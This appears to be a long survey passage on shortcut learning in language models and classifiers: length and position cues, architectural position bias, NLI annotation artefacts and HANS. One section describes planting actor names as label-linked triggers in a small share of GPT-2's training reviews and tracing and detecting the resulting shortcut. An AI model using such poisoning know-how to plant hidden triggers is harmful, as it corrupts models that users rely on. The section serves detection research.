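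Some kinds of variety take much less compute than others. Suppose there are ten triggers and the threshold is exactly 1/10. If all gaps in a range are equally common, a range starting at 1 would have to extend past 12,000, while one starting at 10 would only have to reach 26. Kawata and colleagues measure compute by the average squared gap, since the compute needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. They prove that the solution requiring the least compute uses gaps from 1 to $N_{\text{trg}}$, each with a probability proportional to its length, which makes all the terms $q_\ell/\ell$ equal. For ten triggers, the average squared gap is then 55, against 348 for equally common gaps from 10 to 26.

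### Does it happen in ordinary training?

In the one-layer model, accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps tended to rise as the range of training gaps widened. With more triggers, the range had to be wider. Kawata and colleagues then trained a more conventional transformer with three layers, separate query and key matrices, and AdamW, a standard optimiser that updated all the weights together. They left out the feature that records the previous token, so the network had to learn to identify the previous token. The vocabulary had 32 tokens, one of which was a trigger. Across runs, the shortest gap varied from 4 to 20 and the longest from 4 to 40. Wider ranges again improved accuracy on unequal gaps, although the transition was more gradual.

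They also counted two kinds of error that the theory predicts. In the first, the model copied the token in the middle of the sequence. In the second, it copied from the earliest position where an answer had appeared in training, regardless of sequence length. In the full formula, the second error comes from one of the mixed links, which connects the trigger at the end to the positions where answers occurred and is usually strongest for the shortest gap. Both errors became rarer as the gaps became more varied, which is better evidence for the proposed mechanism than the rise in accuracy alone.

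Training stopped once the model reached 90% accuracy on ordinary sequences, so the experiment does not show whether the shortcut would have lasted. The proof has a similar limit because it covers only one update to each matrix. It also assumes a single layer that receives the previous token directly, and it gives every absolute position its own code.

Kawata and colleagues leave relative position encodings for future work. These encodings would probably not remove the shortcut when the gap is fixed, because the answer is then always the same distance before the second trigger. When the gap varies, that distance varies too.

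The model in this result predicts the next token, and the answer is always in the input, so the layer can learn simply to copy it. A sequence classifier has to learn which tokens indicate which class. The exact threshold therefore may not hold for classifiers, but the main reason for it plausibly does: a signal in a fixed place strengthens one positional link, while a signal that moves strengthens many links weakly.

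### Position and content in language models

Large language models also combine the two kinds of link. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, gave nine models lists of up to 20 facts such as "Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. To find out how a model retrieved the name, they replaced some of its internal values with values from a run on a different list, with the two lists designed so that retrieval by position and by content would give different names. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model, position decided the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where content mattered more. Position is not necessarily a shortcut here, because the model first uses the question to find the right place in the list.

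How much a model retrieves by position rather than content depends on how it encodes position. Enouen and Galhotra applied the same test to 22 models and measured the ratio of answers retrieved by position to answers retrieved by content. The ratio was at least 0.59 in every model that used RoPE uniformly across layers and at most 0.53 in every model that varied the encoding between layers. Because the models differed in many other ways, the researchers also compared small models trained with the same settings. Limiting attention to nearby tokens in half of the layers did not lower the ratio, but also removing RoPE from the other half lowered it to 0.14, compared with 0.30 for a standard RoPE model.

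Relying less on position helped on one task but hurt on another. The model without RoPE in its wide-range layers scored 81% at returning several values stored under one key, compared with 35% for the standard model. But when it had to pick one of four keys that shared two of their four words, it scored 57%, compared with the standard model's 85%.

In *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, Urrutia, Alegría and colleagues (2026) studied how well attention by position and attention by content extend to longer sequences. They trained a transformer on a number task that required attention by position and a letter task that required only attention by content. Attention by content extended more reliably, both in these models and in real-world ones.

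### Bias from the architecture

A transformer can favour some positions even when the training data have no positional bias. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces this to the causal mask. Later tokens receive information from the first token both directly and through every token in between, so the first token's influence accumulates from layer to layer.

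Three tokens are enough to show this. Suppose each token divides its attention equally between itself and all earlier tokens. The influence of the three inputs on the last position is then:

| Layers | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.04 |

Wu and colleagues prove that, under mild limits on the size of the weights, the first token's share of the influence approaches 1 as layers are added, regardless of what the tokens mean. Position encodings that favour nearby tokens counteract this. In a model with $t$ layers and an ALiBi slope of $m$, influence peaks about $t/(e^m-1)$ tokens back. When $m = 0.5$, the peak is 18 or 19 tokens back with 12 layers and 37 tokens back with 24.

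They tested the theory on small attention networks that classified an item by finding a matching item among eight labelled examples. In the training data, the match was equally likely to be in any of the eight positions. The trained networks still favoured early positions, and deeper networks did so more strongly. ALiBi and RoPE both reduced this bias, ALiBi more than RoPE.

Training data can also bias a network towards certain positions. When the match was always at either the beginning or the end of the sequence in training, networks with position embeddings or RoPE learned to favour both ends. Networks with only a causal mask learned to favour just the beginning, even though half of the training matches were at the end.

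*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proved that a causal transformer without positional encodings can represent both absolute and relative positions. If the networks described above had learned to do so, they should have been able to favour the end as well. A two-layer network's failure does not contradict the proof, which shows that such representations are possible, not that training will produce them. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024) also questions how much this possibility matters in practice, because the proof relies on a theorem about networks' capacity to approximate any function.

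Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers* that residual connections keep real language models from collapsing onto the first token. These connections add each layer's input to its output, which preserves what was already at a position. If attention contributes 10% of each layer's output in the three-token example, the third token keeps 81% of the influence after three layers instead of 4%. With the contributions measured in ten pretrained models, the theory predicts that the beginning and end of a text often have more influence than the middle.

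Herasimchyk and colleagues compared these predictions with measured influence across 30 combinations of model and dataset. They defined error as the average distance, as a share of the text's length, that influence would have to move for the predicted profile to match the measured one. The average error was 0.09, versus 0.62 for the theory without residual connections.

Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, measured how much each position contributes to a prediction at each layer. They studied four models released between 2019 and 2024, the newest being Llama 3 8B. They moved a ten-word window through each text one word at a time, so every word they counted appeared once in each position. They then averaged over words to get a profile of each position's importance. The profiles were almost identical for eight natural texts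 and a story with its words shuffled, with correlations above 0.99.

In early layers, the last two of the ten words had 30% to 40% of the importance, compared with 20% if it were spread evenly. This share grew with depth until, in the final layer, nearly all the importance was at the last word. The first words had a small advantage that mostly faded after the early layers.

Wu and colleagues found instead that depth favours the beginning of the sequence, but the two studies measure different things. Wu and colleagues follow the influence of the original tokens through all the layers, whereas Rahimi and colleagues measure the importance of what each position holds at a given layer, which may include information from earlier words. Since the model reads its prediction from the last position, importance has to end up there.

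The high correlations also do not mean that the models ignore content, because averaging over hundreds of words removes most of the effect of any particular word. A model could have the same average profile for two texts and still make very different predictions. The profiles do not isolate the effect of the architecture either, because these models had learned to predict natural text, where recent words are often the most informative.

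## What happens when position or length predicts the label in text?

Researchers can separate the effect of training data from that of architecture by changing the data and keeping the model the same. Three groups have done this for text: one varied the length of reviews, one the position of a word, and one the position of an answer in a document. Each group also tried a remedy.

### When length gives the answer

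*Assessing the Impact of Sequence Length Learning on Classification Tasks* (Baillargeon and Lamontagne, 2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained transformer from 2019, on four datasets. Amazon Polarity and Yelp Polarity contain reviews labeled positive or negative. MNLI and QNLI contain pairs of texts. In MNLI, the model must decide whether the first text implies the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In QNLI, it must decide whether a text answers a question.

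They removed training examples until length alone determined the label. For Yelp, they kept negative reviews longer than 127 tokens and positive reviews shorter than that. For MNLI, they kept entailment pairs of up to 31 tokens, neutral pairs of 32 to 45, and contradiction pairs of more than 45. They then split each test set into examples that followed the length rule and examples that broke it. The table gives accuracy in percent.

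| Dataset | Uncut training data, rule holds | Uncut, rule broken | Cut training data, rule holds | Cut, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 95.1 | 94.1 | 100 | 0 |
| Yelp | 98.0 | 97.1 | 100 | 0 |
| MNLI | 82.1 | 83.3 | 100 | 13.3 |
| QNLI | 91.3 | 91.6 | 100 | 0 |

After training on the cut review data, RoBERTa classified every review by its length. On the full Yelp test set it scored 56%, which is the share of reviews that follow the length rule. RoBERTa-large and two other transformers, Electra and BigBird, did the same on Yelp.

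Total reliance on length is not very surprising in this extreme case. Length predicted every training label, whereas RoBERTa with uncut data gets about 2% of Yelp reviews wrong, so a classifier that maximised training accuracy would also rely on length.

The experiments with partial overlap are more informative. For 50% overlap on Yelp, Baillargeon and Lamontagne kept positive reviews with fewer than 230 tokens and negative reviews with more than 90. Reviews between 90 and 230 tokens could therefore belong to either class, so a model had to use the words to label them all correctly.

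| Overlap in training | Yelp, rule holds | Yelp, rule broken | Amazon, rule holds | Amazon, rule broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncut (88% and 92%) | 98 | 97 | 95 | 94 |
| 80% | 99 | 89 | 97 | 77 |
| 50% | 99 | 43 | 98 | 38 |
| 25% | 100 | 19 | 99 | 15 |
| 0% | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

At 50% overlap, RoBERTa misclassified most of the reviews that broke the length rule, even though its training data contained plenty of reviews whose length did not predict their label. Its accuracy on reviews that followed the rule rose slightly, so a test set with the same skew would have made the model look better.

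The simplest remedy was to delete every training example outside the range of lengths that both classes shared. On the Yelp data with 50% overlap, this raised accuracy on the full test set from 74.6% to 97.8%. At 25% overlap, where only reviews of 100 to 150 tokens remained, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 97.5%. The reviews in the shared range were therefore enough to learn sentiment for reviews of all lengths, and including the others lowered accuracy. This remedy requires some overlap in length between the classes and enough data to discard part of it.

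The other remedy kept all the examples but changed their lengths. Baillargeon and Lamontagne inserted blanks into texts from the shorter class, replaced pairs of words with single blanks in texts from the longer class, and had RoBERTa fill the blanks. The results were mixed. On Yelp, accuracy rose from 64.5% to 79.1% at 25% overlap but fell from 94.4% to 86.6% at 80% overlap. All of these figures come from single training runs, so small differences mean little.

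They also trained one part of RoBERTa at a time on cut data to find where it learns length. Training only the 12 encoder layers produced the full effect, with 100% accuracy where the rule held and 0% where it was broken. Training only the final classification head gave 98% and 51%. The head sees only the encoder's output, so RoBERTa's pretrained summary of a text must already contain information about its length.

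Training only the embeddings, including the position embeddings, gave about 55% on every test set. Baillargeon and Lamontagne found this surprising, since position embeddings seem an obvious source of information about length. But the model had not learned sentiment either, so the result mainly shows that training the embeddings alone is not enough to learn the task. The encoder layers can still get length information from position embeddings even if training leaves those embeddings unchanged.

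### Weight decay in recurrent networks

The problem first came up in work on insurance claims. In *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature*, Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022) wanted to know what makes a claim very costly. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads a sequence one item at a time and updates an internal memory. Costly claims contained 300 documents on average, compared with 50 for ordinary ones, and the network was mostly using this difference in length.

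To isolate the effect, they trained LSTMs on sequences of random vectors whose classes differed only in length. If two classes are equally large and their length distributions overlap by a fraction $o$, a classifier that uses only length can reach an accuracy of at most $1 - o/2$.

| Overlap | Best possible accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 50% | 0.75 | 0.71 |
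| 10% | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The LSTM therefore came close to the maximum unless the overlap was large. On Amazon reviews cut so that length separated the classes, it scored 100% on reviews that followed the length rule and 7.0% on those that broke it. The researchers then edited the rule-breaking reviews, shortening the long positive ones and repeating the text of the short negative ones. Accuracy on these reviews rose to 90.4%, although the edits added no new words. This is stronger evidence that length caused the errors than a comparison between different reviews would be.

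Dropout, which randomly sets part of the input to zero during training, made no difference on the synthetic sequences. Weight decay, which pulls every weight towards zero at each step, did better. At a setting of 0.1, accuracy on the random sequences fell to 50%, as it should. On the Amazon data, a carefully tuned setting of 0.045 raised accuracy on the rule-breaking reviews from 7.0% to 63.9%, and on the full test set from 53.2% to 76.6%. An LSTM trained on uncut data scored 94.7% on the full set, so weight decay recovered a little over half of the lost accuracy.

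Another test was meant to show that weight decay preserves useful features. The researchers say they added an obvious marker to 10% of the positive sequences, and the LSTM with weight decay still scored 100%. But the marker alone could give at most 55% accuracy, and the rest would have to come from length. Either the description is inexact or weight decay had not removed the length shortcut.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne later wrote that weight decay had not eliminated the use of length in their own application, predicting costly claims. The method's success on the Amazon data is therefore weak evidence that it would work elsewhere.

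### Words in unfamiliar places

In named entity recognition, a classifier marks the names of people, organisations and places in a text. In part-of-speech tagging, it labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. Ben Amor, Granitzer and Mitrovic (2023), in *Impact of Position Bias on Language Models in Token Classification*, studied both tasks on naturally skewed datasets. In CoNLL03, a set of news texts, 80% of the sequences have 25 words or fewer, and more than half of the people's names in the training set are among the first five words of a sequence. Earlier work had found a related bias in question answering when most training answers came from the same sentence position.

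In one of their examples, the 2018 transformer BERT correctly labelled the name Bitar as a person in the original sentence, but mislabelled it as an organisation when another sentence came first.

To measure this, they repeated each test sentence up to ten times in one input and scored each copy separately. A word in the tenth copy has the same neighbours as in the first but appears much later in the input. The table compares F1 scores, in percent, for the sentence on its own and for the tenth copy. TweeBank is a part-of-speech dataset of tweets.

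| Model | Position encoding | CoNLL03, alone | CoNLL03, tenth copy | TweeBank, alone | TweeBank, tenth copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | absolute | 90.7 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 74.4 |
| BERT variant | relative | 90.5 | 85.5 | 81.8 | 76.9 |
| ELECTRA | absolute | 91.0 | 83.9 | 69.0 | 57.7 |
| RoFormer | RoPE | 85.3 | 81.4 | 75.4 | 71.3 |
| BLOOM | ALiBi | 75.2 | 68.8 | 84.9 | 62.4 |
| GPT-2 | absolute | 79.2 | 43.3 | 79.3 | 48.7 |

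Scores fell less on a part-of-speech dataset of web text, where BERT's went only from 95.7 to 95.0. For most models, most of the drop occurred by the fifth copy.

The test does not fully isolate position as a cue for the label. A model might do badly on the tenth copy of a sentence because it has learned that names of people come early, which is a shortcut as defined here. It might also do badly because it has rarely processed such late positions or such long inputs, which is a failure to generalise to longer text. An input that repeats the same sentence ten times is also unusual in itself.

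The two remedies, both tested on BERT, help distinguish these explanations. *Random position shifting* numbers the words in a training sentence from a random starting point, so its first five words might have positions 7 to 11 instead of 1 to 5. *Context perturbation* joins several training sentences in random orders. This also moves words to later positions, but it trains the model on longer inputs containing unrelated sentences too.

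On CoNLL03, shifting raised the score for the tenth copy from 88.4 to 89.6, and context perturbation raised it to 90.0. Neither reduced accuracy on the original sentences. Since shifting changes only the position numbers, unfamiliar positions must account for part of the loss. The slightly larger gain from context perturbation suggests that longer inputs account for some of the rest.

Context perturbation also raised the tenth-copy score from 74.4 to 78.1 on TweeBank. Neither method helped on OntoNotes, a larger named-entity dataset with a more even spread of positions. BERT still lost about two points there, and Ben Amor and colleagues could not fully explain why.

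### The place of the answer in a document

The most thorough of the three experiments concerns search. A dense retriever turns the query and each document into vectors, then ranks the documents by how similar their vectors are to the query's. In training, it sees a query $q$, the right document $d_1$ and a number of other documents, and it minimises

$$-\ln \frac{e^{s(q,d_1)/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s(q,d_j)/\tau}},$$

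where $s$ is the similarity and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the cross-entropy loss of a classifier whose classes are the documents in the batch. Choosing the right document is therefore much like choosing the right label.

Position is a less direct shortcut than length, because every document has a beginning, so position alone cannot identify the right document. But if the answer is always at the beginning in training, a retriever can reach a low loss with document vectors that mostly represent the beginning. It then misses answers that appear later in a document.

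Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, divided Wikipedia articles into three equal parts and had a language model write queries that only one part could answer. They kept the 16% of queries for which three separate ranking models all scored the intended part clearly above the others. A language model later judged that 90% of these had an answer in the intended part and nowhere else.

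They then fine-tuned eight pretrained models on four versions of the data, with answers at the beginning, in the middle, at the end or evenly spread. Each of the 32 runs used about 41,000 examples and the same mix of document lengths. The models included encoders such as BERT, whose tokens can attend in both directions, and decoders such as GPT-2, which use a causal mask.

All eight models retrieved best when the answer was near the position that their training data had favoured. To summarise this, Yu and colleagues used the Position Sensitivity Index,

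$$\text{PSI} = 1 - \frac{\text{lowest score}}{\text{highest score}},$$

which compares a model's scores on test questions grouped by the position of the answer. The score is nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher the closer the right document is to the top of the first ten results. For example, across three runs, Qwen3-0.6B trained on beginnings averaged 0.688 for answers in the first 100 characters and 0.399 for answers after the first 500. That gives a PSI of $1 - 0.399/0.688 = 0.42$.

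BERT's results on the same benchmark were:

| Answers in training | PSI | Worst score as a share of best | Mean nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 0.281 | 72% | 0.438 |
| Middle | 0.371 | 63% | 0.432 |
| End | 0.533 | 47% | 0.408 |
| Evenly spread | 0.136 | 86% | 0.487 |

Balanced training reduced BERT's PSI by 74% compared with training on ends. Across all models and three benchmarks, the reduction was 56% to 87%. These percentages use each model's most sensitive skewed run as the baseline. Against the least sensitive skewed run, the reductions on this benchmark were 39% to 76%. Balanced training also gave the best mean score for five of the eight models and came within 0.007 of the best for the other three.

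The beginnings of Wikipedia articles may differ from the ends in content as well as position, so Yu and colleagues moved the same passage to the beginning, middle or end of its document and left everything else unchanged. This changed nDCG@10 by up to 37.7 points on a 100-point scale with skewed training, but by less than one point with balanced training.

Some models kept positional tendencies despite the skewed training. The researchers placed the relevant passage at ten positions in a document and measured the document's similarity to the query. In five of the eight models, similarity peaked where one would expect from the training data. GPT-2's similarity peaked at the last position even after training on beginnings or middles, and only balanced training moved the peak. Similarity peaked at the first position for TinyLlama trained on middles, and at the sixth for BERT trained on ends.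 BERT can process at most 512 tokens, so its training may have left out the ends of the longest documents. In all three models, the rankings still followed the training data.

### Data or architecture?

The retrieval experiment shows that training data can determine the direction of a position bias. Wu and colleagues' theory predicts that a causal mask favours early tokens, yet decoders favoured the ends of texts when their training data did. Encoders, which have no causal mask, learned to favour beginnings from data that favoured beginnings.

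A model can learn these biases only if its architecture supplies information about position. When Yu and colleagues fixed BERT's position embeddings at zero and repeated the training, the preference for beginnings or ends almost vanished, while overall retrieval stayed usable. Removing position encodings is not enough for decoders. The version of TinyLlama in the experiment has none but still learned the biases, probably because its causal mask and its use of the last token to represent the document also carry positional information.

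The loss in accuracy also depends on the model. In the word-labelling test, models fine-tuned on the same CoNLL03 sentences lost between 2 and 36 points. It is unclear from this comparison which feature of the models is responsible, because they also differed in pretraining. For instance, BERT and ELECTRA both use absolute position embeddings, but ELECTRA lost three times as much as BERT.

### Artificial and natural skews

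Natural skews are often much milder than the artificial ones. The median negative Amazon review has 90 tokens and the median positive one has 79, and RoBERTa trained on the uncut data did only one point worse when the length rule was broken. The gap was already 20 points at 80% overlap. Large natural differences also occur, as in the insurance claims, and Baillargeon and Lamontagne suspect that they are more common in private data than in public benchmarks.

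Length can also predict the label in public datasets. According to *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, the neutral label in unaltered MNLI is associated with a second sentence more than 1.5 times as long as the first. Haroon (2026), in *When Benchmarks Mislead*, describes a dataset of Urdu news in which fake articles average 117 words and real ones 35. A multilingual transformer trained on it reached an F1 of 0.93 on articles from the same dataset. On another dataset, where both classes average 160 to 170 words and half the articles are real, the model labelled 99.7% of all articles fake.

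A length shortcut would produce this result, but Haroon did not isolate length as the cause, and the datasets also differ in sources and topics. Cutting all articles to 50 words barely changed accuracy within the first dataset, but it still left many fake articles longer than the average real one. Testing the model trained on shortened articles on the second dataset would have been more informative, but Haroon did not do this.

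The evidence from natural data is better for position. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) found that answers in MS MARCO, a large dataset widely used to train search models, tend to come early in the passage. They cut each passage at a random point and swapped the two parts, which spread the answers almost evenly. A BERT ranker trained on the original passages scored an nDCG@10 of 0.432 on the original test and 0.395 on the rearranged one. After training on rearranged passages, it scored 0.416 on the original test and 0.415 on the rearranged one. The natural skew therefore had a moderate effect, and removing it from the training data slightly lowered the score on the original test.

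Balanced training can lower scores more on other benchmarks. Yu and colleagues tested their retrievers on FEVER and HotpotQA, where most of the evidence is near the beginning of the document. On FEVER, the eight models averaged 0.491 when trained on beginnings and 0.357 with balanced training. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, balanced training scored higher, at 0.393 versus 0.351. Choosing a retriever by its FEVER score would therefore mean picking one that is worse at finding answers later in a document.

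## Can word choice alone give the label away?

In natural language inference, the task behind the MNLI dataset described above, a classifier decides whether one sentence (the *premise*) implies another (the *hypothesis*), contradicts it or does neither. The labels are entailment, contradiction and neutral. A classifier that receives only the hypothesis often does much better than guessing, even though the label describes a relation between the two sentences.

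### How the telltale words got there

For SNLI, an earlier dataset of about 550,000 pairs, crowd workers read photo captions and wrote three hypotheses for each: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) found that workers used a few quick tricks. One caption describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The true hypothesis is vaguer ("at least three people"), the possible one adds a motive (she wants to provide for her family), and the false one inserts "not".

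The instructions may have encouraged this. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers described animals outdoors for entailment, the dogs running to catch a stick for neutral, and the dogs on a couch for contradiction. In the collected data, "animal" and "outdoors" became signs of entailment, "tall" and "sad" of neutral, and "nobody", "sleeping" and "cat" of contradiction.

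Gururangan and colleagues then trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses only words and pairs of adjacent words, on the hypotheses alone. It scored 67.0% on SNLI and 53.9% on MNLI, compared with 34.3% and 35.4% for always choosing the most common label. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) independently trained a recurrent network on the hypotheses of ten datasets. It scored 69.0% on SNLI and beat the most-common-label baseline on six of the ten datasets. They also counted 52 occurrences of "Nobody" in SNLI hypotheses, all in contradictions.

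Besides telltale words, grammatical errors were a clue to the label. One of the ten datasets came from a program that replaced words in existing sentences, and bad replacements often made the hypothesis ungrammatical. Of 50 hypotheses that the network correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of 50 that it correctly labelled as not entailed.

To test whether models that read both sentences rely on such clues, Gururangan and colleagues split the test sets into easy examples, which fastText got right, and hard ones, which it got wrong. The best of three such models scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. This suggests that the models do rely on these clues, but the hard examples may also be harder for other reasons.

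*Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) describes a cleaner test, which replaces the premises with uninformative ones, so any difference in accuracy must come from the hypotheses. RoBERTa's accuracy was still 23.3 points higher on the easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, where it did worse than random guessing.

### Word overlap and HANS

A classifier can also compare the words of the two sentences and ignore their order. Workers sometimes wrote a true hypothesis by deleting words from the premise, so complete overlap became a sign of entailment. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted 2,158 MNLI training pairs that supported this rule and 261 that contradicted it, so the rule is right for 89% of the pairs it covers. About half of the exceptions have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model could handle those with a second shortcut.

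HANS is a shifted test with 30,000 pairs generated from templates. Every hypothesis consists of words from its premise, but only half of the hypotheses follow from the premise. The test covers three versions of the overlap rule, each narrower than the one before. For each version, the table gives an example where it fails and the accuracy of a BERT model trained on MNLI on such examples.

| Rule: the premise implies... | Premise | Hypothesis that does not follow | BERT |
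|---|---|---|---|
| any sentence made of its words | The doctor was paid by the actor. | The doctor paid the actor. | 16% |
| any unbroken run of its words | The doctor near the actor danced. | The actor danced. | 4% |
| any complete phrase or clause in it | If the artist slept, the actor ran. | The artist slept. | 16% |

Guessing would give 50%. BERT scored 95% to 99% on examples where the hypothesis did follow from the premise, and 84% on MNLI's own test set. Three older models did even worse than BERT on most of the examples where the rules fail.

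HANS is also harder than MNLI for people. Crowd workers averaged 76% accuracy and three linguists 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on both labels (75% and 77%), so the overlap rules do not explain their mistakes.

After training on MNLI plus 30,000 examples built like those in HANS, BERT scored 100% on all three types, so its earlier failure doesn't mean it can't represent word order. The original training data contained too few exceptions to correct the rule.

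### Newer models and newer data

BERT still learns to rely on word overlap when trained on MNLI. The automated search in *UNMASK* detected this shortcut again in models trained on MNLI, and correcting for the patterns it found raised accuracy on HANS by up to 12.6 percentage points.

Newer models do better but can still fall below chance. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), LLaMA and Qwen models fine-tuned on a small part of MNLI scored 39.2% and 45.1% on HANS pairs where the hypothesis did not follow. Training with general guidance about the task, written in ordinary language, raised these scores to 47.5% and 50.3%. Because these models were fine-tuned on little data, the results are weak evidence of how the strongest current models would do if simply asked the question.

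According to *LLMs are Frequency Pattern Learners in Natural Language Inference* (2025), language models also rely on word frequency when judging entailment, and fine-tuning on inference datasets increases this reliance. The fine-tuned models did poorly on examples where frequency pointed to the wrong answer.

Word choice revealed the label even more when language models replaced crowd workers as the writers. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave the SNLI instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, all models from 2023. A BERT classifier given only the hypotheses scored 86% to 96% on the resulting datasets, compared with 72% on SNLI. GPT-4 wrote "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times, and 92% of its hypotheses containing "swimming" were contradictions. A simple classifier using only ten words exceeded 60% accuracy on each model's dataset.

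GPT-4's hypotheses also contain the word patterns that give away the label in human-written ones. A hypothesis-only BERT trained on SNLI scored 88% on GPT-4's hypotheses, higher than on SNLI itself. New data written to the same instructions are therefore a poor test of distribution shift, even when the author is different.

Other recent work has found the same kinds of clue. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) uses a hypothesis-only model to steer the main model away from such clues. The hypothesis-only model associated "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" with contradiction. On *SEA-NLI* (2026), a dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, a rule based only on word overlap reached an F1 of 57% before filtering and 40% on a filtered hard subset.

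### Should any single word predict the label?

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in a negative or sarcastic one, so a competent reader judges the whole sentence. In a proper test of understanding, each label should therefore be equally likely given any one word.

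Real data rarely meet this standard, because even a mild bias in the writers makes some words more common in one class. Suppose "amazing" would naturally occur equally often in both classes, but writers discard a fraction $r$ of the negative examples that contain it and start again. For each positive use there are then $1-r$ negative ones, so the positive share is $1/(2-r)$. With $r = 0.2$, it is 56%. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes its deviation from 50% easier to detect.

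To find such words, Gardner and colleagues use a standard statistical test. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat{p}$ of these occurrences have a given label, then

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}},$$

where $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, which is 1/3 for SNLI's three labels. They test about 28,000 words, so some would look suspicious by luck. To guard against this, they divide the significance level of 0.01 by 28,000, which puts the threshold at a $z$ of about 4.96. Here are four invented words:

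| Occurrences | In contradictions | Share | $z$ | Above threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% | 4.5 | no |
| 90 | 45 | 50% | 3.4 | no |
| 900 | 450 | 50% | 10.6 | yes |
| 10,000 | 3,600 | 36% | 5.7 | yes |

Proebsting and Poliak counted the word "sleeping" 1,747 times in part of SNLI, 84% of them in contradictions, which gives a $z$ of about 45. Some high-scoring words are less obvious. "For" and "to" have the highest scores for the neutral label, perhaps because workers often wrote neutral sentences by adding a purpose.

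Gardner and colleagues then checked whether these words affect models. They gave single-word inputs to ALBERT, a small relative of BERT, after training it on SNLI. On average, the 50 words with the highest $z$ for a label raised its probability by 8 to 15 percentage points more than the 50 with the lowest. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth of the size, the difference for a RoBERTa model was only 2 points. As they admit, one-word inputs are very unnatural, so the effect could be different in full sentences.

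*UNMASK* tests whether a classifier relies on surface patterns in full sentences. A language model proposes the patterns, a program keeps those that correlate with a label, and another language model edits examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was using the pattern. Of ten patterns tested on MNLI, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six. On film reviews, the method found no pattern that the classifier relied on. A significant $z$ is therefore a reason to test a model but does not prove that the model has learned a shortcut.

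The obvious objection to the strict position is that some words are legitimate evidence for a label. Gururangan and colleagues point out that "animal" is a more general word for "dog", so deleting examples with such words could remove something the model should learn. Poliak and colleagues found that their hypothesis-only network correctly accepted "Experts were sentient" and rejected "The campaign was sentient", which reflects knowledge about the world. In grammar, the pair "have" and "of" almost determines whether a phrase belongs to a verb or a noun, and Gardner and colleagues do not count this as an artefact.

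They also concede that using "amazing" makes sense if the goal is only to sort reviews accurately. Their claim is best read as a standard for tests of understanding, not for every classifier. It is most convincing for natural language inference, where the task is to compare two sentences. In sentiment classification, relying on a word is not a shortcut in the sense used here if the word keeps predicting the label wherever the classifier is used.

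### Attention heads that decide early

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) traced a word-based shortcut through the parts of a network. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews. They inserted an actor's name that always came with the same label into 0.3% of the training reviews. In one version, Morgan Freeman appeared only in positive reviews and Adam Sandler only in negative ones.

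With only about 72 such reviews among nearly 25,000, accuracy averaged 77% on test reviews with their original names but fell by 33 points when the inserted name pointed to the wrong label. At a frequency of 1%, the drop was 72 points. There is some logic to relying on the names, because in training they were always right, whereas the rest of the text gave this model the right answer only about three times in four.

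To locate the shortcut, the researchers ran the model on a review with the "bad" actor and again with a random name. They then copied the output of one component at a time from the second run into the first and measured how much the gap between the "negative" and "positive" scores changed. A few attention heads in the last layers had the largest direct effect. These *label heads* attend strongly to the name and pass information about the label to the final position, where the model gives its answer. Earlier fully connected layers, especially the first, supply the information that the heads read at the name.

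The heads act at the end of the text, but they copy information from the vector at the actor's name. GPT-2's causal mask prevents later words from affecting that vector, so the label information in it is set before the model processes the rest of the review. Copying only this pathway from a run with the "bad" actor into a run with a random name reproduced 57% of the accuracy drop on positive reviews, so other parts of the network also contribute.

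*Head-based Token Attribution* (HTA) turns this finding into a way of detecting shortcuts. It first selects the set $H$ of heads whose output at the final position $T$ strongly favours one label. It then scores each token $i$ by

$$\text{HTA}(i) = \sum_{h \in H} \alpha^h_{Ti}\,\text{LD}(x_i W^h),$$

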